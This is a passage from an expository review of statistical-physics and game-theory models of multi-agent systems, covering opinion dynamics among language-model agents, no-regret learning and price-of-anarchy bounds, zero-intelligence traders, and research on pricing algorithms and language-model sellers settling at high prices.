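El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of an Ising-type model on language models, reported in *Physics of Agents*. They simulated about 10,000 communities, nearly all with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. In the main experiments, all the agents in a community ran on the same one of four language models but had different personas. Each agent chose between two answers to a mathematics problem, or between agreeing and disagreeing with a political statement. Ties between agents were friendly or unfriendly, and each agent received the messages from its friendly and unfriendly neighbours in separate lists.

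The simplest version of their model gives the probability that agent i chooses +1 as

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Jᵢⱼ is 1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if the agents are not connected. The field gᵢ depends on the agent's persona and the question. This version assumes that unfriendly neighbours repel as strongly as friendly ones attract, and its predictions were sometimes no better than chance. El and colleagues then fitted what they call the three-coupling model, which has separate strengths for the two kinds of tie and a general pull towards any neighbour.

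Since agents rarely change their opinions, a rule that predicts no change would be right most of the time. El and colleagues therefore used a balanced score that gives such a rule only 50 per cent when it predicts one round ahead. On questions they had not used for fitting, the three-coupling model scored between 75 and 86 per cent for the next round, and between 61 and 77 per cent when it predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone. For GPT-4o-mini, they also tested the three-coupling model on three kinds of network they had not used for fitting. It scored between 85 and 98 per cent for the next round and between 60 and 89 per cent for all eight.

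These results show that a few numbers capture much of how the agents influence each other. But El and colleagues fitted those numbers separately for each language model, so the results do not show that the differences between models are irrelevant. On political statements, the fitted pull of friendly neighbours was about three times as strong for GPT-4o-mini as for Gemma-3n-E4B. Unfriendly neighbours repelled GPT-4o-mini agents but slightly attracted Llama-3.1-8B agents. During the discussion, the share of Gemma communities on the right-leaning side of political questions rose from 75 to 96 per cent, while the share of Llama communities stayed close to 53 per cent.

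The few fitted couplings and fields could still be all that matters about a language model for its group's behaviour, as Young's modulus is all that matters about a strut's material. Researchers could then measure these and ignore everything else about the language model. To establish this, they would have to find language models that have the same couplings and fields but differ in other ways, and show that their groups behave alike. A good fit for each language model separately doesn't show this. There is also reason to doubt it, because the three-coupling model ignores what the messages say, and Dhayalkar found that their wording affects the outcome.

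### One difference that decides the outcome

In a task from *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026), a single difference between models decided whether a group succeeded. The task placed 81 agents on a triangular grid, where each took one of three roles. The goal was for no two neighbours to have the same role. Each agent saw only its own role and those of its six neighbours.

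Agents that always choose the best available role can get stuck. Suppose an agent has role C, and its neighbours have three As, two Bs and one C. It has one conflict, but switching to B would give it two and switching to A would give it three. If it stays, the conflict may never disappear. Wang gave the agents a tool that draws a role at random, with weights they choose, and did not tell them when to use it.

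Before running the whole grid, Wang presented single agents with this situation. Claude Opus 5.5 left its role after a weighted draw in 21 of 96 queries, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 4 of 2,096, GPT-6.2 Astra in none of 496, and Qwen3.8-27B in none of 2,096. Wang then used this rate and the rate at which agents change roles when they have no conflict in a simple simulation without language models. In the simulation, Claude had a 94 per cent chance of removing all conflicts within 40 rounds, and the other models had at most an 8 per cent chance.

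The results on the real grid matched. Claude's agents removed every conflict from both starting arrangements that Wang tried, after 22 and 34 rounds. Starting from the first arrangement, the other three models' agents still had 17, 17 and 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. There were few runs and the grid was small, but the rates for single agents come from many queries and differ greatly.

The difference between the models appeared only in a task where some agents had to accept a temporary loss. Wang also asked the same four models to act as spins that score better by matching more of their neighbours, and every model took the majority's side in all 256 queries. Someone who ran only this simpler test might have concluded that the choice of model doesn't matter.

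Whether the random draw matters also depends on the task. Wang had twelve agents travel in opposite directions along three lanes. Claude's agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes with or without the tool, because their answers already varied enough for most agents to get past each other. GPT-6.2 Astra's agents repeated their answers more often, and sorted themselves only in one of the two runs with the tool.

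Wang's result nevertheless supports the use of minimal models. The simulation contained nothing about how the language models work, yet two measured rates were enough to predict which group would succeed. The simulation is a caricature of the kind Batterman and Rice describe, but it applies to a new language model only after someone has measured that model's rates.

### Is there a law that holds for every model?

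Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*. A system in equilibrium satisfies detailed balance, meaning that over time it makes each change as often as the reverse and has no preferred direction around any loop. Suppose an agent turns A into B twice as readily as B into A, and B into C three times as readily as C into B. Detailed balance requires it to turn A into C six times as readily as C into A.

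Song and colleagues asked language models to replace a word with another whose letters also add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. "Wizards", for instance, could become "buzzy". In about 20,000 attempts, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words. These gave 140 loops of three words to check, and the loops agreed with detailed balance within measurement error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on only 5 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 13, which left little to test. An agent that used several language models to search for formulas also came close to detailed balance, with a correlation of 0.92 between measured and expected ratios. Song and colleagues conjecture that detailed balance may hold across different models and prompts, but they also constructed an agent for which it need not hold.

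These experiments concern single agents that revise their own output, and the evidence from groups suggests the opposite. De Nobili obtained different exponents from grids with an even and an odd number of sites per side, most noticeably for Llama 3.1, and interprets this as a sign that the groups are not in equilibrium. This evidence is indirect, because De Nobili did not compare individual changes with their reverses. Wang's grid is a clearer case, because Claude's agents could reach an arrangement without conflicts but could not leave it, since they never made a random draw once they had no conflict, whereas in a magnet at a fixed temperature above zero, any change that can happen can also happen in reverse.

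Even if every language model satisfied detailed balance, that would not put them all in one universality class. All magnets and fluids in equilibrium satisfy it, and they belong to many different classes.

### Groups that mix models

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, whereas an online market may contain agents from many rival firms. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports on a mixed group of DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Mixing models affected at least how the group reached consensus. The mixed group took longer than groups of copies, and influence within it was uneven, with Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large mediating between agents with more extreme positions.

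El and colleagues tested a larger mixed community, with 32 agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each persona appeared once in each half. On new questions, the three-coupling model scored about 82 per cent for political statements and 80 per cent for mathematics when predicting the next round, and 70 and 67 per cent when predicting all eight rounds.

This study comes closest to showing that differences between language models can be ignored, because the fitted rule, as El and colleagues describe it, has no term for which language model an agent runs on. One set of couplings predicted both halves of the community reasonably well. But the test used one network and ran each question once. On mathematics, the scores for the next round were 84 per cent for the DeepSeek agents and 75 per cent for the GPT agents, which suggests that the shared couplings suited the DeepSeek half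 better. Over all eight rounds of the mathematics questions, a simpler rule that used only the community's average opinion did better, with 71 per cent. El and colleagues also used only an even mixture of the two models, so the test does not show whether other proportions would change the community's behaviour.

The Curie–Weiss model gives some idea of what to expect. If a fraction f of the agents has majority-following strength β₁, the rest have β₂, and nobody is biased, the group settles where

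m = f tanh(β₁m) + (1 − f) tanh(β₂m)

For small m, the right-hand side is m times the average strength, so a majority forms when fβ₁ + (1 − f)β₂ exceeds 1. Suppose half the agents have a strength of 0.6 and half have 1.6. The average is 1.1, so the mixed group forms a majority, although the agents with a strength of 0.6 would stay divided on their own. We can therefore predict whether the group forms a majority from the average alone, without knowing which agents have which strength.

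However, biases cancel only if they point in different directions. If models from different firms have learned similar preferences from similar text, a mixed group will drift in the same direction as a group of copies, and its agreement will be little better evidence than theirs. The calculation also assumes that agents respond to other models as they respond to copies of themselves, which may be false if different models word their messages differently. Finally, unlike language models that set prices, the agents in these experiments did not compete with each other for a payoff.

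## When does the outcome not depend on which learning algorithm strategic agents use?

Drivers choosing routes, bidders in auctions and firms in online markets adjust to one another in pursuit of their own payoffs. Some of the overall results can be predicted without knowing how each of them learns. If every agent's learning rule meets a modest standard of success called no regret, then in many games the average cost stays below a fixed limit, whatever mixture of rules the agents use. Related work shows that an auction can realize nearly all the possible gains from trade even when traders bid at random, and that the structure of a game largely predicts how often learning converges. Each of these results covers only one aspect of the agents' behaviour.

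### Regret

Suppose each day a firm's program chooses one of two online marketplaces to sell in, then finds out what it would have earned in the other.

| Day | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Choice | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | B | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | A | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | A | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | B | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | | 12 |

The program earned 12, but would have earned 14 by always choosing A. Its regret is the difference per round, (14 − 12)/5 = 0.4. In general, over n rounds,

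regret = (1/n) × (total payoff of the best single action − total payoff received)

The standard is modest because it compares the algorithm only with repeating a single action. Choosing the better marketplace every day would have earned 20. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the payoffs.

Some sensible rules fail this test. One example in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) is "follow the leader", which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. If payoffs alternate between two actions so that the leader is always the wrong choice, the rule gets nothing in every round, while sticking to either action would have given a payoff in about half of them. Every deterministic rule fails, because an opponent who can predict its choice can make that choice worthless. Exponential weights,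 which picks actions at random but favours those with better records, passes. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round over n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.03.

### From regret to equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one action for each player. If a mediator draws a combination from this distribution and tells each player their action, no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed action in advance. A Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is the special case where the players' actions are independent.

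This connects to learning if the mediator picks a round at random from the record of a repeated game and recommends that each player do what they did in that round. The most a player could gain by committing to a fixed action is then that player's regret. If no player has any regret, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and as everyone's regret shrinks, the record approaches the set of such equilibria. The equilibrium condition for each player involves only that player's regret, so the players can use different algorithms.

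However, the players' choices may never converge. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that Hartline describes, two players who keep responding to each other's last move cycle through the same six combinations of moves forever, although the share of rounds spent on each combination converges.

The set of coarse correlated equilibria can also include odd behaviour. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) considers four players who each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and whose cost is the number of players on their resource. If they spread out, each has a cost of 1. Suppose instead that they always fill either the three even or the three odd resources, chosen at random, with a random pair sharing one. Each player's average cost is then 3/2. Any player could reduce this to 1 by moving each time to the next resource along, which is always empty. But always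 choosing the same resource would have given an average cost of at least 3/2, so no player has any regret.

A stricter standard, no swap regret, rules this out by requiring that no player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. But *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that players can meet this standard perfectly while their choices remain chaotic, and adds that averages over time can hide the chaos.

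### A limit on average cost

Roughgarden showed how to turn low regret into a guarantee for the whole group. His main example is a congestion game, in which players share resources that get slower with use. Suppose each driver picks a route, and the delay on a road with x drivers is ax + b, where a and b are not negative and can differ between roads. Let C(s) be the total delay when the drivers choose the routes s, and let s* be the arrangement with the lowest total delay. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any s,

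Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s)

Each term on the left is the delay one driver would have after switching to their route in s* while everyone else stayed put. The condition limits how much the others' current choices can lengthen these delays.

Take a road that y drivers use in the best arrangement and z drivers use now. A driver who switches to it finds at most z + 1 drivers there, including themselves, and y drivers could make this switch. Together they contribute at most ay(z + 1) + by to the left-hand side. For whole numbers,

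y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

Multiplying by a, adding the b terms and summing over all the roads shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

In the long run, a no-regret driver's average delay is no higher than it would have been on any fixed route, including their route in s*. Add this up over all the drivers, and write C̄ for the average total delay per day. Apart from an error that shrinks with time,

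C̄ ≤ (5/3) C(s*) + (1/3) C̄, so C̄ ≤ (5/2) C(s*)

The total delay therefore averages at most 2.5 times the minimum possible. The proof does not refer to the learning algorithms, and as Roughgarden notes, the bound holds if regret is low "whatever the reason".

An example with three firms sharing six servers shows that the limit cannot be lowered and how much it leaves undetermined. The wait at each server equals the number of firms using it.

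| Firm | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1, H1 | G2, H2, H3 |
| 2 | G2, H2 | G3, H1, H3 |
| 3 | G3, H3 | G1, H1, H2 |

If every firm takes its first option, each waits 2, and the total is 6. If every firm takes its second option, each G server has one user and each H server has two, so each firm waits 5 and the total is 15. A firm that switched back alone would still wait 5 (2 at its G server and 3 at its H server). The firms can stay in either arrangement forever without regret, although the total wait is two and a half times as long in the second. Which arrangement they reach depends on their algorithms and where they start.

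*Learning in Games* (2016) lists a limit of 1.33 for traffic made up of a vast number of drivers who each have a negligible effect. The method also extends well beyond roads. In auctions, it compares the best possible total value with the value the bidders achieve. The limit is 1.58 when the highest bidder wins and pays their bid, and 2 when all bidders pay. The guarantee weakens gradually if the agents fall short of the standard. If every driver's average delay is up to 10 per cent above that of the best fixed route, Roughgarden's formula raises the limit from 2.5 to about 2.9. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), agents need only a logarithmic number of rounds to reach a good approximation.

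But some games are not smooth. When firms build links to form a network, for example, a firm that switches alone to its part of the best network may be cut off, at infinite cost, because the others have not built the links it relies on. Other games have a better guarantee for players at a Nash equilibrium without randomness, but it does not extend to learners. If all players choose a single resource from the same list, with linear delays, the total delay at such an equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible, while the four players who crowd together without regret reach 3/2.

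### When drivers all follow the leader

For any such result, Batterman and Rice ask why the shared features are necessary (Q1), why the other details are irrelevant (Q2) and why such different systems share those features (Q3). The smoothness proof gives an unusually complete answer to Q2 because it covers every low-regret learning rule, including those not yet invented.

For Q1, this example shows what can happen without low regret. Suppose 100 drivers choose among ten identical roads, where the delay in minutes equals the number of drivers on the road. The best arrangement puts ten drivers on each road, for a total delay of 1,000 minutes. But every driver uses the same navigation app, which follows the leader by recommending the road with the lowest total delay so far and breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered road. On the first day, everyone takes road 1. On the second day, road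 1 has the highest total delay, so everyone takes road 2. The drivers move together through all ten roads in this way, then return to road 1.

The total is 10,000 minutes every day, ten times the best possible and four times the limit for no-regret drivers. Each driver also has high regret, because someone who had stayed on one road would have met the crowd one day in ten and driven alone on the others, for an average delay of about 11 minutes instead of 100. Low regret isn't necessary for a good outcome, since drivers who never learn could happen to start in the best arrangement, but without it the guarantee no longer holds.

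### Traders who bid at random

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Since the 1960s, experiments have shown that people trading this way quickly approach the competitive equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand. Economists usually explained this by assuming that traders try to maximize profit. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published simulations that cast doubt on this explanation.

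Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes the origin of "zero-intelligence" traders. Students on a course about program trading traded in a market with six buyers and six sellers, where theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars. Their prices soon settled close to that range. So did the prices in a market of programs that the students had written, although the programs had little in common and the prices stayed more volatile. Gode and Sunder then filled the market with twelve copies of a one-line program. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value for the item. These traders had no memory and did not try to maximize anything, yet they realized about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost exactly the students' share. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for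 a bug that would explain the result.

The explanation lies largely in the market's rules. Suppose a single item goes to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at 1, and a great many others value it at v, which is less than 1. All of them bid at random between zero and their own value. With so many others, the highest of their bids is almost exactly v, so the first buyer wins with probability 1 − v. The expected value of the item to whoever gets it is

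(1 − v) × 1 + v × v = 1 − v + v²

The expected efficiency is never below 75 per cent. Buyers who value the item much less than the first buyer does rarely win it, and little is lost when a buyer who values it almost as much wins. Without a price system, a random buyer would get the item, and the expected efficiency could be close to zero. Sunder reports that letting sellers make offers as well raises the minimum from 75 to 81 per cent. Most markets do better than these worst cases.

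### Efficient trade at the wrong price

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices converged to near the equilibrium, but this claim has held up much less well. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium if supply and demand are asymmetric.

Suppose ten sellers can each supply one item at a cost of 50, and six buyers each value one at 100. Because sellers outnumber buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask less than 50 and nearly always ask more, so the average price stays above this equilibrium. When one random bid meets one random ask, the ask averages about 67 and the bid about 83. Each trade still creates a gain of 50 at any price, and given enough time all six buyers will buy, so the market is fully efficient even though the price is wrong. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders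 Don't Dominate* (2019) reports that Cliff found the same pricing failure in both theory and simulation when supply or demand is flat.

*A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites a later finding that the mathematical basis of Cliff and Bruten's analysis is incorrect, but supports their conclusion with an example in which the average price is 0.438, below the competitive price of 0.52.

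Random traders' prices also vary more from trade to trade than people's do. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared the standard deviation of prices within a trading period. The median was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past offers to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected profit. The auction's rules alone therefore did not produce human-like price variation, but adding a little learning was enough to do so.

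Language models do not reliably produce it either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that their prices converged only partially in a classic double auction, and that the range of prices narrowed steadily, as is typical with people, for only one of the models tested. The division of the gains also depends on the traders. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, describes an IBM experiment in which people traded against programs. Two types of program earned 103 and 102 per cent of what they would have made at the equilibrium price, while the people earned 88 per cent.

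So the rules determine the total gains much more than they determine prices or who profits. Even the total gains depend on whether traders avoid offers at a loss. When Gode and Sunder let random traders make such offers, the high efficiency disappeared. They treated the ban on losses as part of the market's discipline, like a budget. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no real market could enforce the ban, because the organizers don't know what an item is worth to a buyer, and the buyer may well bring more money than the item is worth to them. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a property of the traders, and a form of rationality.

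This makes Q3 easy to answer for the ban on losses, since almost any trader has a reason to avoid losing trades. But random traders also sooner or later offer almost any price that does not lose them money, and real traders may not. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and never bids above 75, while a seller with a cost of 60 never asks for less than 80. Both avoid losses, but they never trade. Strategic traders often hold out like this for a better price. A theorem in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) shows that repeated double auctions lead towards equilibrium under general conditions, but it assumes that traders bid what the goods are worth to them. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, found that a program trained by reinforcement learning could profit by abandoning the simple strategies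 used by zero-intelligence traders. Self-interested traders therefore have a reason to stop behaving as the result requires.

### Which games let learners settle down?

The previous results put limits on outcomes whether or not the agents settle down. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) asked whether the game alone could be used to predict if the agents would settle down.

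The method starts from best replies. A player's best reply is the move that gives the highest payoff against the opponent's last move. If two players take turns making best replies, they end up either at a fixed point, where neither wants to change, or in a cycle. Suppose one shopkeeper wants to be in the same street as a rival, and the rival wants to be in a different one. If there are only two streets, they will keep moving between them in a cycle.

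A game can contain both fixed points and cycles. Pangallo and colleagues estimated how often play will fail to settle as

F = C / (C + n₁)

where C is the number of moves per player that belong to cycles and n₁ is the number of fixed points. A game with one fixed point and one cycle of two moves per player has an F of 2/3. The formula ignores everything else about the payoffs and contains nothing about how the players learn.

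To test it, they generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and ran six learning rules on each from 100 starting points. The rules ranged from simple reinforcement, in which players repeat moves that have brought high payoffs, to one in which players try to anticipate their opponent's learning. They then grouped together games with the same numbers of cycles and fixed points. Across these groups, F accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often play failed to converge, for each of the six rules.

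The agreement holds for averages over many games but is much looser for any particular game. Convergence under different rules coincided only about 60 per cent of the time. Some rules also failed to converge in games without cycles. When Pangallo and colleagues replaced every best reply's payoff with 1 and all other payoffs with 0, the predictions became nearly perfect for all rules except fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole history. So part of the disagreement comes from moves that are almost as good as the best reply, which F leaves out but an imperfect learner may choose.

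Cycles become common as games get larger. With two moves per player and unrelated payoffs, two of the 16 possible patterns of best replies form a cycle that includes every move, so one game in eight has no fixed point. With 30 moves per player, 84 per cent of games have at least one cycle, and 36 per cent have no fixed point. Cycles are even more common in competitive games, where what is good for one player is usually bad for the other. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycle.

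This is a weaker answer to Q2 than the smoothness proof, because it rests on simulations of six rules. Pangallo and colleagues hypothesize that cycles are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure, which makes equilibrium harder to reach. They also acknowledge that real games may differ from random ones. Congestion games, for instance, never have best-reply cycles, however many routes there are. Applying the result to a particular market would require working out its best replies, and the study covers only two-player games.

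### Why would real algorithms have low regret?

Of the three results, the smoothness bound is most like Ronald Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios. Fisher could ignore how a species determines sex because only the number of grandchildren matters to selection, and Roughgarden can ignore how agents learn because only their regret matters to the bound. Both arguments constrain the group but leave individual behaviour largely open. However, Fisher's argument predicts one ratio and explains why selection returns a population to it, whereas the smoothness bound allows a wide range of outcomes and doesn't predict which will occur.

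They also differ in what maintains the required property. Parents who do worse than others leave fewer descendants, whether or not anyone measures their success. A firm may similarly replace a program that does worse than a fixed choice would have, but only if it can tell that the program did worse. Often a program sees only the payoff of the action it took. No-regret algorithms exist for this case too, and Hartline cites a guarantee of 2.63h√(k ln k / n). With ten actions, such a program would need about 17 times as many rounds as one that sees every payoff to get the same guarantee.

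The evidence that real agents have low regret is encouraging but limited. Hartline reports that regular bidders in online advertising auctions are not in equilibrium and that their bids move in cycles, which is compatible with low regret but doesn't establish it. Economists can work out from a record of bids which combinations of regret and private value could have produced it. The bids alone can show that a bidder's regret must have been high, but showing that it was low also requires information about what the item was worth to the bidder. Models that assume low regret have nevertheless predicted bidders' responses to changes in supply better than standard methods have. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models' regret shrank over time in repeated games and on a large share of other decision problems, though all the models tested have since been superseded.

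A firm may also have a good reason to accept regret. Regret is how much more another action would have earned if everyone else had behaved exactly as they did. Two sellers who both keep their prices high may each have large regret, because either would have sold much more by undercutting the other's past prices. But if undercutting would have started a price war, both may be earning more than they would with less regret.

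## How do strategic components make the details matter again?

Arguments that details are irrelevant usually depend on three conditions: the components keep interacting by the same rules, no single component has much effect on the whole, and nobody chose the differences between components for their effect on the macrobehaviour. Molecules meet these conditions. For example, publishing xenon's critical exponents does not change how its atoms attract each other. Pricing programs can violate all three, because firms change their programs in response to their rivals, a program in a market with two sellers sets half the prices, and its designers pick its features to raise profits. The guarantees for no-regret learners still hold, because they require little of each agent, but we can infer little from them about prices or who profits.

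### Learning only from the prices charged

Much of the research on pricing programs uses Q-learning, a form of trial and error. In its simplest version, a program estimates how profitable each price is, usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and revises that estimate based on the profit it made. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let such programs compete in simulated markets. The programs took recent prices and future profits into account, but they could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. Their prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

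Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices that depend on such punishments. Without the punishments, high prices may just mean that the programs have failed to find a better strategy, and a firm would probably replace a program that failed so badly.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, made punishment impossible by using programs with no memory of past prices and no interest in future profits. Two sellers can each supply an item at a cost of 2. Customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10, and a tie splits the sales equally. There are 100 possible prices, about 0.1 apart. A monopoly would charge 10, while competing sellers should end up at 2.03 or 2.13. After each round, a program updates its estimate W for a price p by

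W′(p) = 0.9 W(p) + 0.1 × profit at p

The initial estimates are random numbers between 10 and 20. Since no seller can earn more than 8 in a round, every price at first earns less than its estimate, so the programs try many of them.

Asker and colleagues varied only which estimates a program updates. They ran each version 100 times.

| Estimates updated in each round | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
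|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price, using the exact profit it would have made | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices too, knowing only that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

Prices can get stuck. Suppose both programs charge 8 and earn 3 each. Either could earn almost 6 by charging slightly less, but its estimate for the lower price may date from rounds when its rival charged even less and the program sold nothing. Each such round multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so sixteen of them reduce an estimate of 15 to less than 3. The program then has no reason to try the lower price again, so the estimate never recovers. A program that updates its estimates for every price would correct this one within a round or two and undercut its rival.

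In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) prove that this difference does not depend on the particular numbers. If programs that maximize only current profits update their profit estimates for every price exactly, they can settle only at a competitive equilibrium. If they update only the estimate for the price they charged, they have some chance of settling at any price on the list. The two kinds of program have the same goal, costs and learning speed, so a classification based on those features would group them together.

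Exact updating does not always lead to competitive prices. When Asker and colleagues gave the programs a memory of the last prices and made them weight future profits heavily, the median price was 6.25 with exact updating and 10 without it.

### Too little exploration?

Critics of research on algorithmic collusion suspect that many of the high prices result from too little exploration by the pricing programs. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. They also cite a study in which collusion broke down when programs were moved to a market they had not trained in.

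Asker and colleagues tested both points, with mixed results. With the most exploration they tried, each program charged every price at least 48 times before exploration stopped, and the median price fell only to 4.15, about twice the competitive price. Changing opponents had a large effect. In another version of the market, programs that learned only from the prices they charged averaged 9.08 when playing the partner they had trained with. When paired with a program from a different training run, with no further learning, they averaged about 4.7. So the outcome depended on which programs were paired as well as on their design.

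Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that programs can lock in a high price because they never find out that undercutting is profitable. The same proof applies to the competitive price, so the price the programs end up with can depend on chance in their early experiments. The proof is weak evidence about how often programs lock in a high price, because it considers only the case where every firm charges that price throughout the experimental phase, which may be very unlikely. Chica and colleagues also describe conditions under which the programs do learn to punish price cuts, so both sides of the dispute can be right about different programs.

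It is hard to say which programs real firms resemble. Bichler and colleagues report that margins at German petrol stations rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software. But they find little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning, and we cannot tell from a rise in margins alone what produced it.

### Ignoring a rival's prices

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand statistically from noisy sales figures. An "informed" seller takes its rivals' prices into account, while an "oblivious" one uses only its own prices and sales. In one of their examples, with two sellers and no costs, a seller's average demand is

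2.5 − (its own price) + 0.4 × (its rival's price)

The competitive price is about 1.56, and the collusive price, which maximizes the sellers' total revenue, is about 2.08. An oblivious seller can arrive at either. If its rival's price stays at 1.56 while it experiments, it correctly finds that raising its own price by 1 reduces demand by 1, and its best price is 1.56. But if the two prices happen to rise and fall together, demand seems to fall by only 0.6, because the rival's price rise adds back 0.4. The seller then sets its price as if demand were 2.5 − 0.6p. Two sellers who both make this mistake maximize revenue at p = 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, and so charge the collusive price without trying to.

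Wu and Zeevi simulated this market with experiments that shrank over time. One run ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between, although the sellers' programs were the same each time. Experiments that never shrink break the accidental link between the prices and lead to the competitive outcome, but they keep costing the sellers revenue. Adding an informed seller also leads to the competitive outcome, because it learns the true demand and responds to it. Changing one seller's statistical model can therefore determine the price in the whole market.

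### Markets with different language models

In the previous sections, mixing different components caused few problems. A group of language models that follow majorities to different degrees forms a majority if, on average, they follow strongly enough. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found no such simple rule for prices.

Lee simulated markets with four sellers, each run by a language model told to maximize long-run profit. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash, all cheap and with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. In markets that paired two models, each model ran two sellers. The sellers could not communicate, and Lee did not tell them how demand worked. With a cost of 1 per item, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times,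 for 200 rounds each time. The table gives profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73 | 1.82 | 14 |
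| Claude and DeepSeek | 33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 | 5 |

Averaging the single-model markets would predict a profit of 48 when Gemini and DeepSeek are mixed and 52 when Claude and DeepSeek are mixed. The actual profits were 73 and 33. Lee attributes the difference to the first 30 rounds. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They cut their prices as others undercut them, then almost stopped reacting, so prices stayed at whatever level they had reached. That level was usually higher with a Gemini seller present. The GPT sellers never stopped adjusting, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of the 120 without them.

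The sellers that raised prices did not gain the most. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Because of this small difference, DeepSeek's profit was 87 on the same scale and Gemini's was 59. The price gap lasted because, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. Across the paired markets DeepSeek did best, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each model, but the figures for that market put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

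The evidence that mixing changes profits is weaker than the evidence about stability. With 20 runs per market, none of the seven mixing effects remains significant in Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of runs on consecutive days. Stronger models or a different prompt could also change the ranking. But the markets differed only in which models ran the sellers, and some reached nearly the full monopoly profit while others never settled, so the choice of model is clearly a relevant detail here.

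### Exploiting a learner

A participant who knows how another learns can exploit it. Hartline gives an example based on a 2019 paper by Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan, *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A leader chooses between Up and Down, and a learner chooses between Left, Middle and Right. In a version with convenient numbers, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's listed first.

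| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
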